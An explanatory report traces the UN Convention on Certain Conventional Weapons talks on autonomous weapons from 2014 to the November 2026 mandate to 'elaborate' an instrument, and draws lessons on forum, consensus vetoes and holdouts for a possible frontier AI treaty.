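# What the stalled autonomous weapons talks suggest for frontier AI treaties

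## What are the Geneva talks, and why compare them with a frontier AI treaty?

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether international law needs new rules for autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets on their own. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms that cause needless suffering or cannot spare civilians. Since 2017, most of the discussion has taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts open to every state that belongs to the treaty. The group has not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Some people now want an international agreement on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and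 they have good reason to ask why the Geneva talks have gone so slowly.

### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, selects a target and applies force to it without further human action. This paraphrases the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The person who activates the weapon does not choose the specific object it will hit. The weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, movement or a radar reflection, and it attacks when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of, say, one type of military vehicle.

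The close-in weapon system, a fast-firing gun that many warships carry against incoming missiles, is an example. A sailor puts the gun into automatic mode. When its radar detects an object whose speed and heading fit the profile of a missile, the gun fires without human approval, though a supervisor can cancel the engagement.

A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. A landmine does, with a pressure plate as its sensor and a very crude target profile, and the ICRC classes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Apart from mines, armed forces have so far mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, often in places without civilians and almost always under live human supervision. The ICRC is worried about the trend towards swarms, a wider range of targets, and more "loitering munitions", which circle over an area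 until they find something to strike.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because its operator watches a video feed, chooses the target and gives the order to fire. This is true even if the aircraft flies its own route or holds its aim on a target the operator has already chosen. The definition also excludes "decision support" software, which sifts surveillance data and recommends targets but leaves the decision to an officer. The ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* lists these tools as a separate source of risk. The boundary is less clear in practice, since an officer who approves a machine's list without checking it is still formally the one who decided.

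UN documents usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and states have argued for years about what it covers. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, an essay on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) attributes much of the halting progress in Geneva to disputes over that term and the phrase "meaningful human control".

### How the CCW works

States adopted the CCW in October 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) explains in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* that the treaty's purpose is to ban or restrict specific weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering to combatants or affect civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains almost no rules about weapons. It is a framework that sets out how states join it, amend it and add to it. The weapons rules are in protocols, which are separate binding agreements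 attached to the framework, each covering one kind of weapon.

A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may take up others later, or never. The United States, for instance, became a party in March 1995 but accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons only in January 2009, as the UN's treaty register, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, records. The 128 parties in UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* include the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, India and Israel. Iran, North Korea and Indonesia are among the absentees. Each protocol has its own, smaller membership:

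| Protocol | Adopted | What it does | Parties, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Bans weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays cannot detect | 121 |
| II | 1980 | Restricts mines and booby traps | 96 |
| III | 1980 | Bans attacks on civilians with incendiary weapons | 117 |
| IV | 1995 | Bans lasers designed to blind permanently | 111 |
| II, amended | May 1996 | Tightens the mine rules and bans anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find | 107 |
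| V | November 2003 | Sets duties to clear unexploded and abandoned munitions | 99 |

The claim that the CCW has made no weapons law for about thirty years is therefore half right. The parties have not banned or restricted any further type of weapon since May 1996, thirty years before the November 2026 meeting. But in 2003 they adopted a new protocol, their most recent, which is as binding as the others. It deals with what munitions leave behind on the ground and does not ban any weapon.

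In 2006 the parties tried but failed to agree on a protocol about mines other than anti-personnel mines, after what Austria's delegate called five years of intensive work, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. In 2011, after four years of work, they rejected a protocol on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. By then, governments that wanted outright bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions had agreed on them in separate treaties, in 1997 and 2008 respectively.

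The ban on blinding lasers is the precedent that supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons like best, because states agreed on it before anyone had used the weapon. In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), legal consultant Natalie Nunn concludes from the CCW's protocols that the convention works well when states draw a narrow, technically clear line early, and badly when armies already rely on the weapon. This rule fits the record, though six texts are a small sample. It is less encouraging for autonomous weapons than the laser precedent alone, because navies have relied on close-in guns for years. Nunn proposes prohibiting only machines that select and attack people without meaningful human control, and regulating the others.

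### One objection is enough

The CCW works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no participating state objects. A government that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it through, or object and block it, however many others want it. The campaign group Human Rights Watch complained in *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) that a few countries had used this power at that year's review conference, the five-yearly meeting of the parties, to prevent progress on both incendiary and autonomous weapons.

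The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) does not require consensus, and the word appears nowhere in it. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties, if it numbers at least eighteen, can call a conference to consider a new protocol. The conference then adopts the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted without a vote. According to *Majorities, Not Consensus*, from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, the delegates of 1980 did not vote because they could not agree on voting rules. Later conferences treated the absence of a vote as a precedent. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) did not settle the matter, since the rule on decisions only refers back to Article 8.

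The parties could in principle reinterpret their treaty to allow voting, but they would have to make that decision by consensus, and any state that wants to keep its veto could block it by objecting. A majority can start a negotiation under the CCW, but concluding it still requires consensus.

The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, pointed out in *Cluster Bomb Protocol's Status Uncertain* that all parties must agree to add a new protocol, but the protocol binds only the countries that ratify it. A government can therefore use its veto to stop the others from adopting a protocol that it never intended to join.

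Consensus protects any state that prefers no text to the proposed one, not only reluctant military powers. The United States and other countries that used or stockpiled cluster munitions backed a 2011 protocol on the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) recounts that the protocol failed after more than fifty states said there was no consensus for it. Many critics had already joined the stricter 2008 ban and saw the new text as a way of weakening it. Pakistan, a producer, objected for the opposite reason. According to the Arms Control Association, it considered the protocol's 1980 cut-off date arbitrary and discriminatory.

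The 1980 convention also provides no way to check whether states comply, which matters for any comparison with AI. West Germany had proposed a committee of experts to verify alleged violations, but the conference left it out. France and Italy put their regret at the omission on record. When China signed in 1981, it declared that the lack of supervision or verification weakened the convention's binding force, according to the United Nations register.

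### Forum, mandate and legal form

Much of the disagreement in Geneva is about procedure, and a few terms recur. A forum is a body in which states negotiate, with its own membership and decision rule. The CCW is one forum, and the UN General Assembly is another. In the General Assembly, every member state has a seat and a majority can pass a resolution.

A mandate is the agreed wording that sets out what a negotiating or expert body may do, and by when. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) reproduces the mandate that the parties gave the expert group in 2023. The group's task was to agree by consensus on "elements of an instrument", and it was to do so "without prejudging its nature". "Elements" are the ingredients of an agreement rather than a draft of one. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a political declaration, and the closing phrase leaves open which. The mandate did not instruct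 the group to negotiate. It also gave the group only ten days of meetings a year, so counting the years the talks have lasted overstates the time spent meeting.

A binding instrument, such as a CCW protocol, creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. Soft norms are principles, declarations and pledges that create no such obligations, though a state that ignores them may face political consequences. The eleven guiding principles that the expert group identified in 2018 and 2019 are soft norms.

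### Frontier AI, and what a treaty on it would limit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The same system can write software, summarise a contract and look for weaknesses in a computer network, whereas a close-in gun does one job. Frontier systems soon become ordinary, so a treaty that listed them by name would quickly become outdated.

A frontier AI treaty would be a binding agreement among states to limit or set conditions on the building or use of frontier AI systems. Researchers have published drafts. States might cap the computing power used to train a system, require safety tests before release, require protection against the theft of a finished model, or ban some systems altogether. Chesterman thinks the main thing missing from global AI governance is a set of red lines, above all against AI that people could neither control nor contain, and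 would add a minimum of transparency so that someone can trace what a system does to a responsible person, company or state. Most of these limits would fall on companies first, because a small number of private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. A government that signed a treaty would have to make those firms comply.

### Why the Geneva talks are the usual comparison

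There is no frontier AI treaty to learn from, and international rule-making on AI has a short history. According to Chesterman, the military track came first, when the CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2014. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted non-binding recommendations on AI ethics in 2021, and serious attention to the most advanced models began only around 2022. The Geneva talks are therefore the longest attempt to write international rules for a technology that AI increasingly drives.

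The talks also include the governments that matter most for a frontier AI treaty, which is unusual in AI governance. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, all G7 members, had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred others had joined none. The CCW includes both the United States and China, the two countries with the leading AI developers. Both sent delegations to the parties' meeting in November 2025, as did Russia, Britain, France, India, Israel, Japan and South Korea, according to the United Nations report. If these governments will one day have to agree on frontier AI, it helps to know how they have behaved in talks on a narrower subject.

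The two cases are only partly alike. Armed forces order and use autonomous weapons, while private companies build frontier AI and sell it to almost anyone. The CCW governs conduct in war, whereas a frontier AI treaty would have to govern what happens in data centres in peacetime. The comparison is too loose to predict what would happen to a frontier AI treaty, but it can show how particular choices about negotiation have worked out with much the same governments. Anyone drafting a frontier AI treaty would face three of these choices.

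One question is which forum gives an agreement the best chance of being reached and of making a difference afterward. States could negotiate in a body where nearly every state has a seat and a veto, in one that can decide by vote, or in a smaller group that others join later.

Another problem is holdouts, states that decline to join what most others want or that block it. Chesterman observes that in Geneva, governments better able to deploy the weapons have tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. Is a treaty worth having without the countries that lead in the technology, and what is lost by waiting for them?

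The remaining choice is whether states should begin with voluntary commitments and hope these become law, or insist on binding rules from the start.

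## What did the talks produce between 2013 and September 2026?

By September 2026 the talks had produced eleven non-binding guiding principles, a series of reports and, in the last week of the expert group's mandate, an agreed set of "elements" that a future treaty might contain. They had not led to negotiations, and no mandate had committed the parties to "negotiate". The mandates had progressed slowly, with the parties agreeing first to "discuss" the subject, later to "consider" proposals and "elaborate" measures, and later still to "formulate" elements.

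### From a call for a moratorium to a blocked treaty, 2013 to 2018

The subject reached the UN as a human rights question. In spring 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that every government should suspend the testing, production and use of what he called "lethal autonomous robotics" until states had agreed on rules. The council can pass resolutions by majority vote, but the CCW parties, who took up the subject that November, decide by consensus. They called for an informal meeting of experts to "discuss the questions" that such weapons raised, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

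Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and reported to the parties, who then set up the formal expert group. It first met in November 2017.

Austria, Brazil and Chile made the first serious push for a treaty in August 2018, when they proposed a mandate to negotiate one. Klare (2018), in *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’*, counted about two dozen countries in favour of a legal prohibition, including China. France and Germany led other countries that wanted only a political declaration on keeping humans in control of deadly force. The United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea rejected both. Joshua Dorosin, a State Department lawyer, told the meeting that it was premature to negotiate a treaty, a declaration or even a code of conduct. Yet nearly every government there said it opposed deploying fully autonomous weapons, so much of the dispute was about whether to put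 that position in a formal document. The group recommended more talks, and the parties gave it seven days in 2019, the year it completed the guiding principles.

### The failure of 2021 and the recovery of 2023

Supporters of a treaty then aimed for the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021. Human Rights Watch (2021) urged the parties to adopt a negotiating mandate there, and to take the matter to another forum if they failed. The expert group met for twenty days that year, more than in any other. Klare (2022) writes in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that the group reportedly made significant progress towards outlining a legal measure, but that Russia and other opponents stopped it from submitting a report on its work to the conference.

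The conference ended on 17 December with an agreement that the group should meet for ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) names the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel as opponents of any binding restriction. The American delegate called the outcome "a dream mandate" for everyone, because it ruled nothing out. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesperson for the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, called it "a complete failure". The American position had shifted slightly. Three years earlier the United States had considered a code of conduct premature, and now it recommended one as the alternative to a treaty. Brazil, Chile and Mexico said they would consider working outside the CCW.

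In March 2022, less than two weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to the group's agenda, and delegates held informal discussions instead. The consensus rule covers procedure as well as substance, so a single government can hold up formal discussions as easily as a treaty.

For 2023 the parties asked the group to "intensify the consideration of proposals", according to a draft report under the expert group's UN abbreviation, GGE on LAWS (2023). This time, in May 2023, the group agreed that states must comply with international humanitarian law throughout the life of an autonomous weapon. It also agreed that they should limit the types of target a system may engage and the duration and scope of its operations, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) records. Later drafts repeated these limits almost word for word.

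### "Elements of an instrument"

In November 2023, the group received its first three-year mandate, which was to formulate "elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature", according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* by the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. The deadline was the Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026, though the parties hoped for a result before the end of 2025.

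Governments that wanted a treaty saw the elements as the beginnings of a protocol. They could cite the word "instrument" and the instruction to take account of the existing CCW protocols, all of which are binding. Those that did not want a treaty could cite "without prejudging its nature" and join the same work, expecting it to end in a declaration or in nothing. Three years of meetings did not reconcile these readings. Türkiye and Austria had accepted the same document but disagreed about what should follow. On the last afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record that the group's work should neither lead to a binding instrument nor form the basis for one. A week later, Austria told a preparatory meeting for the review conference that the elements should now be the basis of a negotiating mandate.

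The vagueness helped delegates compromise. In the final week, Portugal's delegate argued that they had more room to be flexible because they were not negotiating a treaty. France also said the text was not a treaty, and that it could live with the draft. The chair took the same position when he opened the session, reading out the mandate and saying "Nothing less, but also nothing more," according to the transcript (United Nations, 2026).

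### The rolling text and its two tiers

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the talks from 2024. At that year's second session he introduced a "rolling text", a single draft that combined states' proposals and that he revised after each round of comments. Delegates then had to argue over its wording, which in den Bosch later said moved them "from political positioning to legal, military and technological consideration". In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of his draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025).

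Any government could reopen any paragraph of the draft until the last night of the talks. This weakness was by design, since under the opening lines of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, no part had reached consensus until the whole text had.

The December version shows what the "two-tier approach" means in practice. The first tier consists of prohibitions. States may not use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, or that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law. Nor may they use one whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. The second tier covers every other autonomous weapon. Armed forces may use these, but with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the draft breaks down into practical measures:

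- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- preventing the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning
- making sure that people can deactivate the system in time, or that it can disable itself
- keeping it within a defined perimeter and using it only against military objects

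Further provisions deal with legal reviews, testing, training and accountability.

Most of the first tier repeats existing law, which already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, autonomous or not. The second tier would have changed what armies do, but its practical measures are worded with "should". The draft omits a ban on systems that target people, which Human Rights Watch had wanted in 2021. Even so, Bonnie Docherty called the combination of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework when she addressed the group on 1 September 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

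### The last week

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on the morning of Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day, records his reasons for each change. One of them shows the damage the mandate's ambiguity could do.

Earlier drafts had included a paragraph saying that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, but "should" risked weakening existing duties. In den Bosch could not find a verb that suited both a treaty and a declaration, so he removed the paragraph and left the subject to possible later negotiations. A frontier AI treaty would consist largely of rules like those in the deleted paragraph, which covered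 what states may build and transfer.

Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned that further cuts would jeopardize the whole package. The Belgian delegate said, "The only way to build from here is up." The United States was satisfied with the overall approach and described the remaining work, on how the draft stated the law, as "really a technical exercise".

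The paragraphs on the role of humans went to an informal session that evening. On Friday afternoon the chair, in den Bosch, suspended the formal meeting, proposed to "stop the clock" and asked delegates to return at 7.30 pm. The delegates adopted the report in the early hours of Saturday 5 September. Because of the stopped clock, in den Bosch later gave the adoption date as Friday 4 September.

The text shrank again between Thursday's warnings and Saturday morning. On Thursday, Armenia had welcomed the text's safeguards on reliability, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists reliability among the terms missing from the final version, along with predictability, explainability and traceability. On Friday afternoon, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a provision on mission parameters. The following week, France listed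 limits on a system's power to change those parameters among the missing elements, so delegates seem to have dropped those limits on the final evening.

| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Text adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful systems | States "shall refrain" | Paragraph removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | References removed |
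| Law that human control should uphold | International law, especially humanitarian law | Narrowed to humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed |
| System changing its own mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Missing, according to France |
| Legal review of modified systems | States should review significant modifications | No agreement |

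Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. Austria, more diplomatically, blamed "a few delegations" for fundamental changes at the last minute. But none of the governments that had warned against further cuts blocked the result. They wanted a text more than any one passage in it, and under a consensus rule that gives more bargaining power to states that are more willing to end the talks without a text.

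### What the delegates adopted

The adopted report defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Diplomats call this a "characterization" to avoid committing themselves to it permanently. On Friday afternoon, In den Bosch read his understanding of the paragraph into the record. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. Under that reading, a government could not exempt a weapon by saying it was meant for something else. The group had considered proposals based on primary function and design purpose but had not adopted them.

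He also distinguished choosing targets from describing them. If officers identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, they have chosen the targets, and that use falls outside the definition. If they tell the weapon to look for tanks and it decides which objects to attack, the weapon falls inside the definition, even though people set the category. Describing targets this way is close to the ICRC's idea of a target profile. Before the session, ICRC (2026) had called the definition the foundation for the rest of the draft and asked states not to narrow it.

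The report keeps the two-tier structure and the prohibitions on systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. It also includes measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life and a section on accountability. The report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, according to in den Bosch's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting a week later.

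That last requirement is weaker than it sounds. In December the phrase was "human judgement and control", where "human" applied to both nouns. In September delegates spoke of "control and human judgment", and Italy's delegate added that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly". A commander who sets limits in advance and then leaves the weapon to operate on its own could plausibly satisfy this. Türkiye stated for the record that the wording does not require constant direct human control and sets no new legal standard. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance that officers could have used to apply human judgement and control.

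Türkiye also said it read "must", which remained in several paragraphs, as reflecting only duties that a state already has and binding each state only as far as those duties go. On this reading, a government could accept every paragraph without changing anything it does.

### Counting the days

The table counts the weekdays within the official dates of each session from 2014 to 2026.

| Year | Sessions | Days |
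|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 13–16 May | 4 |
| 2015 | 13–17 April | 5 |
| 2016 | 11–15 April | 5 |
| 2017 | 13–17 November | 5 |
| 2018 | 9–13 April, 27–31 August | 10 |
| 2019 | 25–29 March, 20–21 August | 7 |
| 2020 | 21–25 September | 5 |
| 2021 | 3–13 August, 24 September–1 October, 2–8 December | 20 |
| 2022 | 7–11 March, 25–29 July | 10 |
| 2023 | 6–10 March, 15–19 May | 10 |
| 2024–2026 | Two five-day sessions each year | 30 |
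| Total | | 111 |

The sum is 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 7 + 5 + 20 + 10 + 10 + 30 = 111 days, or about five months of working weeks. This slightly overstates the formal time because it includes the days in March 2022 when delegates met informally. It leaves out the annual meetings of the parties and the many consultations that in den Bosch held between sessions. The annual meetings could be very short. The one in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

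So scheduling explains part of the slowness. But the parties also set the schedule by consensus, and more days would not have changed the minds of governments that opposed a treaty. The twenty days of talks in 2021 led to the worst outcome of the period. After the September 2026 session, the United States asked for a multi-year mandate with more annual sessions. Panama, which wanted a treaty, doubted that more discussion was worth the cost and proposed at most five days if the new mandate resembled the old one.

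### Convergence or dilution?

In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported that diplomats and arms control experts saw the text as the most substantial progress in more than a decade of talks. Its headline, which describes 128 states as agreeing, overstates the support, because 128 is the whole membership and silence counts as consent.

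There is nevertheless good evidence for the defenders' view. The United States, which would not negotiate even a code of conduct in 2018, joined consensus in 2026 on a text with prohibitions and regulations. It praised the definition as something that had "long eluded us" and spoke of the work needed "to develop an instrument". Russia had helped to stop the group's report in 2021, but it did not block the 2026 report and hoped that the review conference would endorse it. India called the elements a strong and carefully balanced foundation. The definition is probably the most durable gain, because governments can no longer delay negotiations by arguing that nobody knows what the talks are about.

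Critics say the text would require too little. Human Rights Watch called it "significantly watered down", and Austria found it well below expectations. *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales, 2026), published in the Spanish newspaper *Público*, reported that the UN had defined the weapons but diluted control over them. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) makes the more basic argument that existing law governs human decisions, and that new rules need to reach beyond individual human intent because some weapons now kill without a person choosing the target. The group insisted that people and states remain responsible, but that principle does not settle whom a court should hold responsible for a particular death.

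The critics are right about the content, as a comparison with the December draft shows. Some of them were still hopeful. Human Rights Watch thought that even the weakened text was enough of a basis for negotiations, and it counted 76 states in favour of starting them. Of those states, 70 were CCW parties, a majority of the membership.

Russia's statement a week after the adoption is harder to reconcile with that hope. Its delegate welcomed the report but said Russia's position was unchanged. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and thought each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. It had agreed to a list of elements without agreeing that they should bind anyone, which the 2023 mandate allowed.

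At the end of the report, the group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the work should continue. That left the conference to decide in November whether the elements would become a treaty, and one objection would again be enough to prevent it.

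## How did broad support for a treaty become a weaker mandate in November 2026?

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026. The parties had to decide what to do with the elements that the expert group had agreed in September. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Early on Saturday, the delegates told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding.

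The count of 98 comes from campaigners and measures support for a binding instrument in principle. Human Rights Watch's September count of 76 covered only states ready to negotiate, and six of those were not parties to the CCW, so the 98 probably include some non-parties too. The figure is still believable, because a Reuters report, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), also put support at some 100 states, though Reuters may have relied on the campaign's count. If as many as ten of the 98 were non-parties, the other 88 would still be more than two thirds of the CCW's 128 parties, which would be enough to win most votes, but the CCW does not make decisions by voting.

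### The opening proposals

Governments arrived with incompatible plans for the expert group. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted it to negotiate a new protocol within a year. In their 13 November paper, they argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating instead of repeating the discussion, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report that compares the conference papers. A second proposal, in the conference documents, also called for a binding protocol but gave the group until 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed the two-year plan early in the week and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline.

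The Europeans were divided. Three of the seven states behind the one-year plan belong to the European Union, but the EU as a whole asked for an "ambitious negotiating mandate" without specifying the legal form (EconoTimes, *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear*, 2026). Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico and NPR. These proposals probably helped the EU keep a common position, but they also gave Russia and the United States reason to think that some sympathetic governments would settle for less than a protocol.

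The United States had proposed a five-year mandate on 4 November. It wanted a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031.

| Proposal | What the expert group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Two-year plan | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
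| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal form | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The decision combined the deadline from the two-year plan with the number of meeting days from the American plan. The group will meet for twenty days over two years, which is fewer days than the seven states wanted for 2027 alone.

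### Russia and the agenda

Delegates needed an agenda before they could formally discuss any of these plans, and Russia would not accept one unless the conference limited when observers could speak. Observers, who attend without being parties to the CCW, include campaign groups and the EU. The EU has attended CCW meetings since 1995 and in recent years has often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine.

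Russia had made the same demand a few days earlier at two annual meetings, on the protocols about mines and explosive remnants of war. Under the terms described in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), observers would speak in a single slot at the end of the day, "in a non-politicised manner", and the slot would end if any party reported a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and Germany and other EU members objected that one delegation would be taking over the president's powers. The United States and Panama also objected to the terms. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda.

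Russia had used this tactic in November 2024, when it tied the rules of procedure to restrictions on observers and the parties held their annual meeting informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024). A year later Australia (2025) submitted a paper on behalf of fifty states, including itself, defending observers' participation. Even so, that year's meeting lasted 31 minutes. Reaching Critical Will recorded that Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, who presided, explained that he had been nominated on the understanding that the meeting would follow a shortened format.

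*Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda again on the first Monday of the review conference. Delegates avoided the objection by talking informally behind closed doors. But Russia also kept observers out, Stanciuc reports, so by the end of the week the EU as an institution had less say than Russia's own terms would have given it. There is no public record of the bargaining, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from drafts that delegates passed on and diplomats who spoke to reporters.

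### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that advocates a treaty, and his account of the last two days is partisan. It is also the most detailed, and the news agencies' reports match its main steps. The starting text was the two-year plan, under which the group would "negotiate" a binding protocol.

| When | Wording under discussion | What supporters of a treaty gave up |
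|---|---|---|
| Thursday evening | The two-year plan, with all its operative parts in square brackets | Any agreed starting point |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", with new rules "where appropriate" | A familiar legal form and a firm promise of new rules |
| Friday night | A "protocol" | Nothing in legal force |
| Later that night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" | The assurance that all the rules would bind |
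| Later still | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption that the result would be a protocol |
| About 2 am | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding rules |
| By 3.30 am | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The commitment to negotiate, and to prohibit or restrict anything |

The term "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework. Such a protocol might have set out general duties and left the specific ones for later. Going back to "protocol" made the text clearer and briefly stronger than it had been that afternoon.

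The mandate weakened most when the delegates replaced "protocol" with "instrument", which need not be binding. The intermediate wording would have softened this change with a presumption that the instrument would be binding, so a government that wanted a voluntary text would have had to argue against that default. Once the presumption was removed, neither side had to justify its position more than the other.

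At 2 am, the draft mandate still included a duty to negotiate and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions, both of which supporters of a treaty wanted. Russia reportedly objected to both. Although the convention's full title already begins with the words "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions", the reference in the mandate would have required the new instrument to forbid or limit something. Without it, the instrument could consist entirely of advice on how to apply existing law.

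Both verb phrases that opponents preferred came from earlier mandates. "Consider and formulate", which appeared on Thursday as an alternative to "negotiate", came from the 2023 mandate (reprinted in United Nations, 2025). "Elaborate, by consensus" came from the December 2021 mandate (reprinted in United Nations, 2022), but the group was then to elaborate "possible measures" and is now to elaborate an instrument. The task has become more definite over five years, but the parties have still not told anyone to negotiate.

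### What the conference adopted

Press accounts of the result conflict. EconoTimes reported that the conference had closed with a final declaration and no clear mandate, but it published that story on Friday afternoon, about twelve hours before the deal, and relied on a draft of the final report. Politico, citing Stanciuc, reported that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. The Express Tribune's headline, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), could leave readers expecting regulation by that year.

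The UN disarmament office has posted the adopted final document, and 日本時事新聞 summarises it. The parties formally endorsed the September elements and adopted the new mandate. They did not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, and they left out the final declaration's preamble because they could not agree on it. They also did not formally review how the convention and its protocols are working, which is the usual purpose of a review conference. The document does not name the governments that objected or give their reasons.

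The mandate leaves open whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol. The expert group is to produce, by consensus, an instrument that sets out the principles and requirements of international humanitarian law for autonomous weapons and explains how states should implement them. It must also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. In its report, the group is to recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

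The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, at an estimated cost of $348,700. Its chair will brief the parties at their meeting on 10–12 November 2027, and the group will submit its report to their 2028 meeting. The parties also added one full-time post to the small unit that supports the convention.

This process could still produce a binding protocol, but a single government could block it by objecting when the group settles the text or its recommendation on legal form, or when the parties decide whether to adopt a protocol.

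### How consensus bargaining works

A state that would be content with no result loses little by blocking the agenda. Because the other delegations need the meeting time, it can demand something in return for letting work begin. In an article that Løvold quotes, Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement", and that the ability to withhold agreement in such a system "can generate disproportionate leverage".
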